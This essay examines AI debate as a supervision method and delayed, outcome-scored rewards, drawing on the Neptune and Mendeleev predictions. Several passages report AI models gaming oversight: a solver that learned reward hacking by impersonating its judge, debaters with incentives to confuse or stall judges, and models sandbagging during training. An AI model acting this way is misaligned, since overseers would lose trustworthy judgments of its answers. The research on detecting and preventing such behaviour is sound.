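# Confirmed predictions and delayed rewards for AI debaters

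## How an AI debate is judged, and what a later outcome could add

AI debate is a method for training and supervising language models. Two models, called debaters, argue over a question before a judge, who may be a person or another model. The debater the judge prefers earns the reward. Researchers proposed the method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Someone who could never answer a question alone may still be able to tell which of two arguments is flawed.

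The judge rewards the debater who is more convincing when the debate ends, which can penalise a correct prediction made before the evidence for it is available. Suppose two debaters argue in March over whether a drug that did well in small trials will fail its large trial, which reports in November. Almost everything the judge can read favours the drug. One debater predicts failure, arguing that the patients in the small trials were badly chosen, but the point is technical and the judge gives failure a 20% chance. That debater loses, and training makes the model less likely to argue that way again. If the drug then fails the large trial, nobody corrects that training. An observation can settle this kind of argument, as the sighting of Neptune did in 1846, so a developer could in principle hold back part of the reward until November.

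### The 2018 protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the basic game in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

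The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The model trains by self-play, as the program AlphaZero did to learn Go. It debates copies of itself, and as it gets better at finding flaws, its opponent has to get better at avoiding them. After training, a user needs only the answer from step 2.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because each debater challenges the other's previous statement, the judge only has to decide the last point in dispute, without considering every argument for and against the two places.

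Debate rests on the hope that, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They call this an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their first test, a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing which pixels to show it, the right answer won 88.9% of the time. This was an easy test for debate, because the debaters could not lie about a pixel and the classifier started with no bias toward any answer.

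A human judge has opinions, and a refutation helps only if the judge recognises it as one. The 2018 proposal raises the worry that a debater might open with a falsehood the judge believes, and that no reply would then change the judge's mind. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, therefore proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. Even in their very simple mathematical model, debaters have incentives to confuse the judge or to stall. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gives a fuller list of conditions for a safety argument based on debate. Human judgments must reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that people actually judge. The protocol must block "obfuscated arguments",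 which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with any feasible amount of computation. Developers also need evidence that the models are not holding back strong strategies during training. Buhl and colleagues do not think that anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from debate.

Claims about the future are also hard to judge because nobody can observe the outcome yet. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin shows heads if the coin stays hidden. The result of the drug trial in March is partly like that hidden coin. The debaters can still argue about the odds, and a good debate may help the judge reach a sensible probability, but he can't learn the result from it.

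### How well judges do at present

Human judges are usually somewhat more accurate after a debate than before it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, assess 121 factual claims about the disease. The judge questioned two AI debaters on opposite sides in 448 sessions, and in another 448 questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time (consultancy). Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. AI judges prompted to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% after debate.

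*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar material: 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start from a false general belief about the topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while consultancy again did not improve it. Debate corrected some mistaken priors, but more than four in ten verdicts were still wrong.

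AI judges did worse at changing their minds. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. One result bears directly on the debater with the unpopular forecast. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer in 16.5% of cases but a wrong answer in only 8.6%. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

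One problem is that style affects verdicts as well as substance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, use more jargon, rely on fallacies or exploit first impressions. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side had named the real culprit. No single technique had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so the figure measures the effect of rewrites chosen for their persuasiveness. Training also selects for whatever sways the judge, so this selection is a weaker objection to the result than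 it may seem.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) blame the incentive to persuade, and replace debate with a procedure in which the two models work together to find the point on which they disagree. Non-expert AI judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this procedure, compared with 49.2% with standard debate.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models mark stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems as correct or incorrect, with and without a second strong model criticising the answer. The critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at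 telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely repeating them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, a critic should help less with forecasts, because a judge can trace a counterexample through a program, but in March he can check only some of what a debater says about the trial, and not its result.

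Those experiments measured judges, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning in which an AI model supplies the reward). At Google DeepMind, they had the same Gemini model play two roles, a solver that wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and a critic that criticised them. A weaker Gemini model, which was not updated during training, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

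Without the critic, the solver soon learned reward hacking, exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at mathematics. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge. With the critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the truth for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it.

A third run used no judge and rewarded the solver for matching the answer key. It reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on a judge's opinion and training on the answer key. Debate needed a word limit, because in early trials without one the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length.

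A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues may matter more for delayed rewards than their main results. They used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly, and they suspect the cause was noisy feedback or a judge that was hard to sway. A model can evidently learn which solutions are correct much faster than it learns to convince a particular judge.

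All these experimenters know the error rates because they had an answer key, which real supervision often lacks. A reader commenting on UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* objects that experiments cannot establish how often human judges err on questions when no true answers are available for comparison. The answers to some of those questions will become known later.

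### Scoring a forecast against an event

To score a forecast against what happened, a developer needs a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a reward. The formula should not give the forecaster a reason to state a probability it doesn't believe. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects its best score from stating the probability it believes, and strictly proper if it expects a worse score from stating any other.

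Let $p$ be the stated probability that the event will happen, and let $y$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, train language models with several such rules, among them the two best known, the Brier and the logarithmic score. Written as rewards, so that higher is better, they are

$$S_{\text{Brier}} = -(p-y)^2$$

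$$S_{\log} = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

In the drug trial example, the debater puts the chance of failure at 70% and the judge puts it at 20%. If the trial fails, the debater's Brier reward is −(0.7 − 1)² = −0.09 and the judge's is −0.64. Their logarithmic rewards, using natural logarithms, are −0.36 and −1.61. If the trial succeeds, the judge gets the higher reward under both rules. The Brier rewards are then −0.49 for the debater and −0.04 for the judge, and the logarithmic rewards are −1.20 and −0.22.

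It takes one line of algebra to see why the Brier rule favours honesty. If the forecaster really believes that the probability is $q$ and states $p$, its expected reward is

$$-(p-q)^2 - q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on the probability $p$ that the debater states, and the first is largest, at zero, when $p$ equals the probability $q$ that it believes. A debater that believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of −0.21 if it states 70%, and −0.25 if it states either 50% or 90%. A more obvious scheme gives a reward of $p$ if the event happens and $1-p$ if it does not. Under that scheme, the same debater would expect 0.58 from stating 70% and 0.70 from stating 100%, so it would be trained to exaggerate its confidence.

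The two proper rules differ mainly in how they treat extreme mistakes. The worst possible Brier reward is −1, while the logarithmic reward for giving zero probability to something that then happens is minus infinity. Turtel and colleagues therefore limit forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which makes the worst possible logarithmic reward about −6.9.

Scores also show whether a judge's confidence deserves trust, which a count of right and wrong verdicts does not. In the COVID-19 study, Rahman and colleagues report Brier scores for the judges' final confidence, where lower is better, of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

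### The verdict, the later belief and the event

A debater's reward can depend on the judge's verdict at the end of the debate, on what the judge believes after further argument, or on the outcome of the event being debated.

The 2018 protocol uses the judge's verdict, which is available immediately for any question, including questions of value that no event will ever settle. The verdict need not be a simple win or loss. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give one debater any score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score, which would discourage a debater that is behind from gambling wildly. A graded verdict still measures only how convinced the judge is at the time of the debate. In the drug case, it would make the loss smaller without changing who lost.

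A reward could instead depend on the judge's belief after more argument. The original proposal is close to this, since a debate ends only when the losing side does not think another statement could change the judge's mind. It also suggests asking for the judge's opinion at several points to see whether it has settled. Market making is a protocol that uses changes in the judge's belief as the training signal, with one model predicting the judge's final belief and another earning reward by changing it. Suppose that three more rounds on patient selection raise the judge's probability of failure from 20% to 45%. A debater that had made a sound argument that took time to persuade the judge would then get some credit for it. But the target is still an opinion. A model that puts the probability of failure at 70%, but is rewarded for predicting the judge's final belief, does best to say 45%. And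 if jargon sways the judge, more rounds give the debaters more chances to use it.

Only a reward based on the actual outcome avoids depending on how easily the judge is persuaded. This delayed-outcome reward comes at resolution, when an event or a stated rule settles whether the forecast was right. A person or machine still has to judge what happened, but that is far easier than judging the forecast in advance. In Turtel and colleagues' set-up, a separate resolver records the outcome from later evidence without seeing the forecast or its reasoning, so the forecaster can't persuade it. A developer could also score the judge's own probabilities against the outcome and reward a debater for how much its arguments improved them.

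A reward based on the later outcome is delayed and noisy. A well-calibrated judge who gives failure a 20% chance should still see failure one time in five, so a single failed trial does not prove that his judgment in March was poor or that the debater's was good. The reward becomes informative over many forecasts. It also depends on the probability the debater gave, not on its argument. A debater that predicted failure because it understood the patient selection gets the same reward of −0.09 as one that gave the same 70% on a hunch.

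## What the discovery of Neptune and of Mendeleev's elements settled

The discoveries of Neptune and of Mendeleev's elements confirmed predictions but left more open than popular accounts suggest, even though both are standard examples of a prediction that ended a scientific dispute. On the night of 23 September 1846, an astronomer in Berlin found Neptune less than a degree from where a calculation had placed it. Within a year, a Harvard mathematician was arguing that the calculation was right by luck. Chemistry had a comparable success between 1875 and 1886, when chemists discovered three elements that Dmitri Mendeleev had described in advance. Scholars still disagree about how many chemists those discoveries won over.

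### A planet that strayed from its tables

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then searched old star catalogues and found that observers had recorded it about twenty times since 1690, each time taking it for a star. In 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard compiled tables of its future positions. Even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, he could not find an orbit that fitted both the old sightings and the recent ones. He decided that the old observers had been careless and fitted his tables to the recent data alone. Uranus drifted away from these tables too, and by the mid-1840s the gap was nearly two arcminutes, about a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width and far larger than a competent observer's error.

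Astronomers proposed several explanations for the irregularities in Uranus's motion. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, at first suspected a mistake in the calculated effects of the known planets. Others proposed a thin medium that slowed Uranus down, a large unseen moon, or a collision with a comet. Some wondered whether Newton's inverse-square law of gravity no longer held exactly so far from the Sun. Another possibility was a more distant planet, whose gravity could explain the irregularities, as NASA notes in its history of the discovery. Airy doubted in 1837 that anyone could ever work out where such a planet was. But if someone could, observers would know where to point a telescope, whereas a change to Newton's law would give them no new object to look for.

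Astronomers could already compute how a known planet disturbs another's orbit, but John Couch Adams in Cambridge and Urbain Le Verrier in Paris had to infer an unknown planet from the disturbance in Uranus's orbit. They did not know the planet's mass, its distance, the shape of its orbit or its position along it. They could not trust the accepted orbit of Uranus either, because Bouvard had fitted it without the extra planet. To reduce the number of unknowns, both men first assumed that the planet was about 39 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. They took this figure from Bode's law, a rule of thumb that each planet lies roughly twice as far out as the one before. They then adjusted the other quantities until the remaining errors in Uranus's position were small, and later repeated the work with somewhat shorter distances.

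Adams took up the problem in 1843 and left a predicted position for Airy in October 1845. According to Physics Today's *The curious aftermath of Neptune’s discovery*, Airy ignored his computations, though he did write back with one question, which Adams didn't answer. Le Verrier started in the summer of 1845 and published a position in June 1846 that was within about a degree of Adams's. Nobody had yet knowingly seen the planet, but the agreement between two independent calculations led Airy, who had seen both, to take it seriously enough to ask James Challis at the Cambridge Observatory to look for it. *Historic Dispute*, an encyclopedia article on the priority question, recounts that Challis observed Neptune in August without recognising it.

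Le Verrier presented a final position to the French Academy on 31 August and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle searched on 23 September, calling out the stars he saw so that a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, could check them against a chart. According to Scientific American, Galle and d'Arrest had better star maps than the British. The search took less than an hour, according to the American Physical Society. On 25 September Galle wrote to Le Verrier. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, translates his opening words as "The planet whose position you predicted really exists."

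After that, nobody needed a new law of gravity to explain Uranus, and the argument turned to who deserved the credit. John Herschel, William's son, first named Adams in public in a letter of 1 October, which angered the French, according to Astronomy magazine. In a passage that History of Information reproduces, Adams conceded that Le Verrier had published first and had led Galle to the planet. Adams's forecast is hard to judge because he produced several solutions over the year and published none before the discovery. Historians usually put his position of October 1845 about two degrees from the planet, while *The discovery of Neptune*, a short online history, gives an error of 12 degrees. Le Verrier had published one position before the discovery, so anyone could check it.

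### Right direction, wrong orbit

Several astronomers had seen Neptune earlier and taken it for a star. Astronomers used one such sighting, from 1795, to work out the planet's real orbit within months of its discovery. The orbit was much smaller than either Le Verrier or Adams had predicted. Le Verrier had put the planet at 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, with a year of 217 Earth years. Adams's later solution put it at 37 times, with a year of 227. The real figures are 30 and 165. William Lassell found a moon of Neptune 17 days after the planet was discovered, and astronomers could estimate the planet's mass from the moon's motion. The mass is about half of Le Verrier's figure and a third of Adams's.

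Benjamin Peirce, the Harvard mathematician, concluded in 1847 that Galle had found, by a "happy accident", a different planet from the one in the calculations. Le Verrier had stated limits as well as a best estimate, and had ruled out any planet nearer to the Sun than 35 times the Earth's distance, but Neptune was well inside that limit. Peirce also pointed out that a planet at about 35.3 times the Earth's distance would take exactly two and a half times as long as Uranus to orbit the Sun. Near such a ratio the pulls between two planets build up differently, so in his view a solution for planets beyond that distance could not simply be applied to planets inside it.

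Peirce was right about the orbit, but his claim that the discovery was an accident was weaker, because Galle needed only a direction, and the data fixed the direction best. Uranus overtook Neptune in 1822, and the pull between them was strongest in the decades around that date. To produce the observed errors, any unseen planet had to lie in roughly Neptune's direction during those decades. The data fixed its mass and distance less well, since a heavier planet farther away pulls about as hard as a lighter one nearby. The predicted orbits were also quite elongated, which brought Le Verrier's hypothetical planet to within about 32 times the Earth's distance from the Sun at its closest, near those same decades. The agreement was temporary, and by 1900 an observer following Le Verrier's orbit would have missed Neptune by more than twenty degrees.

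Galle's observation confirmed one consequence of Le Verrier's calculation, Neptune's position in 1846, but within months further observations refuted several others. A developer who scored Le Verrier only on the position would have given him nearly full marks, but would have failed him if the score had depended on the distance, with the limits he had stated.

### Vulcan, and what a forecast tests

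Le Verrier used the same reasoning a second time. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly round the Sun, mostly because of the pull of the other planets. In 1859 he reported that it moved 38 arcseconds per century more than their pull would cause, which later astronomers raised to 43. He proposed an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, then told him of seeing a small black disc cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier questioned him in person and believed him, and the proposed planet became known as Vulcan.

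Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades. It did not cross the Sun when it should have. Two American observers reported seeing it during the eclipse of 1878, but their positions disagreed and nobody confirmed the sightings. The idea survived because believers could say that the planet was too small to see in the Sun's glare, or that a ring of dust caused Mercury's extra motion. Others tried changing the law of gravity. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that gravity would account for Mercury's motion if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, but the Moon's motion later counted against this. In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing 43 arcseconds from general relativity, his new theory of gravity, without adjusting anything to fit Mercury, so astronomers no longer needed Vulcan to explain its orbit.

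Le Verrier had reasoned in the same way both times, and before the telescopes reported back nobody could have told from the reasoning alone which inference was sound. The difficulty is that nobody can calculate a planet's path from Newton's law by itself. The calculation also needs a list of the bodies that pull on the planet, their masses, and the assumption that nothing else interferes. Philosophers call these extra premises auxiliary assumptions. If $T$ is the theory, $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the auxiliary assumptions and $e$ is the predicted observation, then

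$$T \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n \Rightarrow e$$

If $e$ turns out false, at least one premise on the left is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. This is often called the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. The false premise was the list of planets in the case of Uranus, and Newton's law in the case of Mercury, where the list was good enough.

A successful prediction is ambiguous too, because the sighting of Neptune supported Newton's law together with a revised list of planets. *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* reports that the philosopher John Worrall therefore separates two pieces of evidence. Adams and Le Verrier had inferred an extra planet from the errors in Uranus's predicted position, so the law's fit to those errors did not support it. The sighting of Neptune did, because nobody had used it to make the theory fit. Even so, the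 sighting did not show that the law held everywhere. Newton's law is very nearly exact at Uranus's distance from the Sun but measurably wrong at Mercury's.

The drug trial has the same structure. If the drug fails, the debater who blamed the choice of patients in the earlier trials will claim that the result supports her. Her opponent can answer that the doctors in the large trial gave too low a dose, or that patients stopped taking the tablets.

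### Three elements described in advance

By the 1860s chemists knew more than sixty elements and had measured their atomic weights, meaning how heavy an atom of each is relative to a hydrogen atom. In 1869 Mendeleev listed the elements in order of atomic weight and found that similar chemical properties recurred at intervals. Lothar Meyer, in Germany, had essentially the same table but trusted it less. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, quote his warning that it would be "rash to change the accepted atomic weights" on so uncertain a basis. Mendeleev regarded the pattern as a law of nature and was ready to declare some measurements wrong and some elements missing. In his Faraday Lecture of 1889, *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, he said that the law had thereby "exposed itself at once to destruction".

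Only Mendeleev took the risk. Scerri, in *The periodic table and the turn to practice*, attributes this to temperament and surroundings. German chemists discouraged speculation, while Mendeleev modelled himself on Newton and had a young Russian society and journal that tolerated speculation.

Mendeleev estimated a missing element's properties from those of its neighbours in the table. He demonstrated the method on selenium, a known element. The atomic weights of the four elements around it (32, 75, 80 and 127.5) average 78.6, close to selenium's measured weight of 79. He did not apply the method strictly. Scerri and Worrall find that it gives 70.9 for gallium, and that Mendeleev published a lower, more accurate figure without explaining the change. Unlike the prediction of Neptune, his predictions did not rest on an equation from which anyone else could have derived the same numbers.

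In 1871 Mendeleev described three missing elements at length. He named each by adding the Sanskrit prefix *eka*, "one", to the name of the known element above it in its column. The table below compares some of his predictions with modern measurements. Atomic volume is atomic weight divided by density. The melting points and the entry on solubility come from Scerri and Worrall's list of his mistakes.

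| Element and discovery | Property | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium (eka-aluminium), 1875 | Atomic weight | about 68 | 69.7 |
| | Density, g/cm³ | about 6.0 | 5.9 |
| | Atomic volume | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| | Melting point | between aluminium's (660 °C) and indium's (about 155 °C) | 30 °C |
| Scandium (eka-boron), 1879 | Atomic weight | about 44 | 45.0 |
| | Atomic volume | 15 | 15.0 |
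| | Solubility of its sulphate | lower than that of aluminium sulphate | not lower |
| Germanium (eka-silicon), 1886 | Atomic weight | about 72 | 72.6 |
| | Density, g/cm³ | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| | Atomic volume | 13 | 13.7 |
| | Melting point | very high | below 1,000 °C |

Gallium melts in the hand, and Mendeleev claimed in 1879 that this was to be expected, citing as proof a trend in other columns of the periodic table. He had never used this kind of argument to make a prediction, and Scerri and Worrall found no sign that other chemists accepted this one.

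Mendeleev had a better case over gallium's density. He had never handled the metal, but he found a mistake in its discoverer's measurement. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran had discovered gallium by studying its spectrum, without knowing of Mendeleev's work, and measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev wrote to the journal of the French Academy to say that this was his eka-aluminium. Boisbaudran suspected him of claiming the discovery, and at first insisted that the metal's properties differed from the predictions. Boisbaudran then found that sodium had contaminated his sample, measured again and obtained 5.935, very close to the predicted value of about 6.0.

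This sequence should worry anyone who wants to score forecasts, because the forecaster prompted the second measurement and it agreed with him. Scerri and Worrall consider whether Boisbaudran bent his results to suit Mendeleev and think it extremely unlikely, because he stubbornly kept denying that the prediction had helped him. The modern figure supports their view. But for tellurium, new measurements agreed with Mendeleev and were wrong. His first paper had stated that its atomic weight must lie between 123 and 126 and could not be 128. *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* recounts that chemists measured it again and got results of about 124 to 126, whereas the modern value is 127.6.

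Deciding which prediction a discovery had confirmed was also harder than it now looks. When Clemens Winkler discovered germanium, some chemists took it for a missing relative of antimony. Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, says that Mendeleev identified it as eka-cadmium, a prediction that would have failed. Meyer and another chemist, Viktor von Richter, recognised it as eka-silicon.

### The predictions that failed

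Mendeleev made many more predictions than the famous three. Stewart reviews ten others, which Mendeleev mentioned briefly and without argument. Five were good, including the elements now called technetium, rhenium and polonium. The other five were in a part of the table where Mendeleev expected the ordinary columns to continue, but which is actually occupied by the lanthanides, metals that closely resemble one another.

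Late in life Mendeleev added two elements lighter than hydrogen. One was the ether, the substance that physicists had supposed to carry light, and he estimated its atomic weight with the same confidence as gallium's. Scerri and Worrall show how he did it. Xenon is 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon 9.5 times as heavy as helium. Mendeleev extended this series to a next ratio of 23.6, which gave 0.17 for the ether. The other element was coronium, which he inferred from a green line in the light of the Sun's outer atmosphere. The line comes from iron that has lost many of its electrons.

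Scerri's scorecard of Mendeleev's predictions, which Stewart quotes, lists eight successes and seven failures. Stewart thinks this is too harsh. He counts the five lanthanide failures as one mistake repeated five times, and excludes the ether and coronium because Mendeleev's reasoning about them was unconnected to the properties of any known element.

Mendeleev's score under the Brier rule depends heavily on how his predictions are counted. Suppose he had given every prediction a probability of 95%. His average reward would be −0.0025, almost perfect, for the three famous elements alone, but −0.42 for all fifteen, which is worse than the −0.25 he would have earned by answering 50% each time. On Stewart's count, with eight successes and one failure, it would be −0.10. The first figure is better than the second because it leaves out the failures. The second and third differ because of a real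 disagreement about whether forecasts that share a single mistaken premise should count separately.

### Whether the predictions won chemists over

In the popular account, chemists paid little attention to Mendeleev's table until gallium and scandium were discovered, after which the Royal Society gave him its Davy Medal in 1882. The philosophers Patrick Maher and Peter Lipton both relied on this story. Lipton wrote that "sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions", where the accommodations were the elements chemists already knew. Maher noted that the 1871 table rested on 62 known elements and that the two discoveries raised the total only to 64. He argued that such a small increase in the data could not explain why chemists became much more confident that the third element Mendeleev had predicted would appear, so they must have been impressed that he had predicted the first two.

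Scerri and Worrall dispute the chronology. Mendeleev's first paper, in 1869, already contained question marks at atomic weights of 45, 68 and 70, so chemists never had the table without the predictions. A German translation appeared at once, which suggests that chemists did not dismiss the paper. Maher could reply that he meant the change from unconfirmed to confirmed predictions. He would then need evidence that chemists were sceptical before 1875 and convinced soon after, and the only evidence he and Lipton offer is the medal.

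The medal is poor evidence. The Royal Society awarded it jointly to Mendeleev and Meyer, although Meyer had not predicted the new elements. The citation, which Scerri and Worrall print in full, praises the "marvellous regularity" in the properties of known elements and does not mention gallium, scandium or any other new element.

Unlike Maher and Lipton, the historian Stephen Brush read chemistry journals and textbooks from the United States, Britain, France and Germany. He concluded that the periodic law attracted little attention until chemists began to find the missing elements. References to it in journals rose sharply after the discovery of gallium. But of the 197 articles from 1871 to 1890 that mention the law, 132 do not mention the confirmed predictions. Of the 244 textbooks he examined, 76 mention the law, and 43 of those mention the predictions. Brush ranks the law's account of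 the known elements first among chemists' reasons for accepting it, its corrections of atomic weights second and its predictions of new elements third.

Scerri and Worrall take the fact that so many writers did not mention the predictions as a sign that the predictions did not matter especially. That goes a little too far, because a textbook author who had become interested in the table because of gallium might still write mostly about chlorine and sodium, which his students would use. The counts do refute Lipton's view that the sixty known elements hardly mattered beside the two new ones, but they cannot establish how much any particular chemist's opinion changed, or why.

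Individual chemists differed over how much the predictions mattered. William Crookes wrote in 1877 that he awaited eka-silicon with "anxious interest" for the light it would throw on the theory, which suggests he regarded the forecast as a test. The same article described the table's grouping of known elements as powerful support. In 1881, six years after gallium was discovered, Adolphe Wurtz in Paris was still unpersuaded by the predictions. He thought the system an important generalisation, but objected that gallium's atomic weight differed from the predicted one. He also pointed out that cobalt and nickel have almost the same atomic weight, so if chemists had not known one of them, the table would have given no reason to look for it.

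Mendeleev also forecast corrections to accepted atomic weights. In the 1860s chemists calculated an element's atomic weight by multiplying the amount that combines with one unit of hydrogen by the element's valence, the number of bonds its atom forms. If they had the valence wrong, the atomic weight was wrong by a simple ratio. For uranium, the accepted combining amount was 60 and the accepted valence was 2, giving 120. The table had no suitable place for an element with that weight, so Mendeleev doubled the valence and proposed 240. For beryllium he reduced the valence from 3 to 2, lowering the atomic weight from about 14 to about 9. Lars Fredrik Nilson and Otto Pettersson later confirmed the new value from beryllium chloride gas, using a method that did not depend on the table.

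Mendeleev considered the beryllium result as important as the discovery of scandium, and *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* uses this to defend the importance of prediction. Nobody knew whether Mendeleev's corrections were right when he proposed them, so they belong with his predictions of new elements. Together, the two explain why chemists accepted the table. Scerri and Worrall agree that the corrections mattered a great deal, so this part of the dispute is mostly about what to call them. Mendeleev was also not a neutral judge of why he succeeded.

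Argon is Scerri and Worrall's main example on the other side, because no one had predicted it. Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay presented the gas to the Royal Society in January 1895. They used the speed of sound in it to calculate the ratio of its specific heats at constant pressure and constant volume, which was 1.66. At that ratio, all the molecules' energy goes into moving from place to place and none into spinning or vibrating, which implies that each molecule is a single atom. That made the atomic weight about 40, where the periodic table had no gap. Mendeleev preferred to think that the gas was a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule. Rayleigh and Ramsay suggested that it might be a mixture of 93.3% of an element of weight 37 and 6.7% of one of weight 82. They had chosen the proportions to make the average 40, and nobody took up the idea.

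Ramsay eventually gave argon, helium and similar gases a new column. This could have failed, since each gas had to fit between particular neighbours in its row. The column also left a space at atomic weight 20, which Ramsay and Morris Travers filled in 1898 when they found neon. Mendeleev called the outcome a "glorious confirmation" of his law, and Scerri and Worrall judge that other chemists valued it as highly as the predicted elements. Argon did not fit as neatly as their account implies. Rayleigh and Ramsay had measured its atomic weight at 39.9, which is higher than that of the next element, potassium, at 39.1. Mendeleev's 1904 table gives argon as 38.

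In *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions of the properties of gallium and scandium*, Akeroyd (2010) presents evidence that Boisbaudran and Per Teodor Cleve, who worked on scandium, had already thought from triads that these elements might exist. A triad is a set of three similar elements in which the middle one's atomic weight is close to the average of the other two, and chemists had been collecting examples for decades before Mendeleev. The atomic weights of aluminium (27) and indium (113) average 70, which is close to gallium's. If triads and Mendeleev's system both led chemists to expect gallium, its discovery gave them little reason to prefer Mendeleev's system.

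Akeroyd names uranium and germanium as the successes that did count independently for Mendeleev. This seems right for uranium but more doubtful for germanium, since the average of silicon at 28 and tin at 118 is 73, and the English chemist John Newlands had predicted an element of that weight in 1865. Mendeleev's advantage over the triads was mostly the detail of his predictions. Averaging two weights doesn't give a density, and Mendeleev corrected Boisbaudran on density.

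### From forecast to answer

The waits ranged from a few weeks to most of a lifetime.

| Forecast | Made | Answered | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune, Le Verrier's final position | August 1846 | September 1846 | 23 days |
| Gallium | 1869 | 1875 | 6 years |
| Scandium | 1869 | 1879 | 10 years |
| Germanium | 1869 | 1886 | 17 years |
| Vulcan | 1859 | 1915 | 56 years |
| Technetium | 1871 | late 1930s | more than 65 years |

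Le Verrier got a quick answer because he specified where to look, and an astronomer with a good telescope and a good star map could check in an evening. Mendeleev did not specify any experiment that would produce the missing element. As Scerri and Worrall point out, he could describe an element and suggest which known ones it would resemble, but someone still had to come across it, and Boisbaudran found gallium without looking for Mendeleev's eka-aluminium. Until then, the absence of gallium was hardly evidence against Mendeleev. The question of whether Vulcan existed remained unresolved for a long time for a similar reason, since each failed search ruled out only a planet large enough for that observer to see.

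The discovery of Neptune showed that a body with about the predicted pull lay in about the predicted direction, so the motion of Uranus gave no reason to alter Newton's law. It did not establish the size of the planet's orbit or the cause of any other discrepancy. The discoveries of gallium, scandium and germanium showed that the pattern among known elements extended to unknown ones, at least in the middle of the table, but left open whether atomic weight was the right way to order them. Mendeleev believed all his life that it was, which is why he was wrong about tellurium and had trouble with argon. In 1914 Henry Moseley showed that the order depends on atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus, which explained the positions of both elements.

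## Whether a prediction counts for more than an explanation after the fact

Stephen Brush's count of how many chemists mentioned gallium can't show whether gallium should have carried more weight than the elements they already knew. Philosophers have argued about this question since the nineteenth century. They contrast prediction with accommodation, in which a theory explains a fact that the theorist used in building it. The view that predictions give stronger support is called predictivism. For AI debate, the answer determines what a developer gains by making a debater forecast the trial's result beforehand instead of explaining it afterward.

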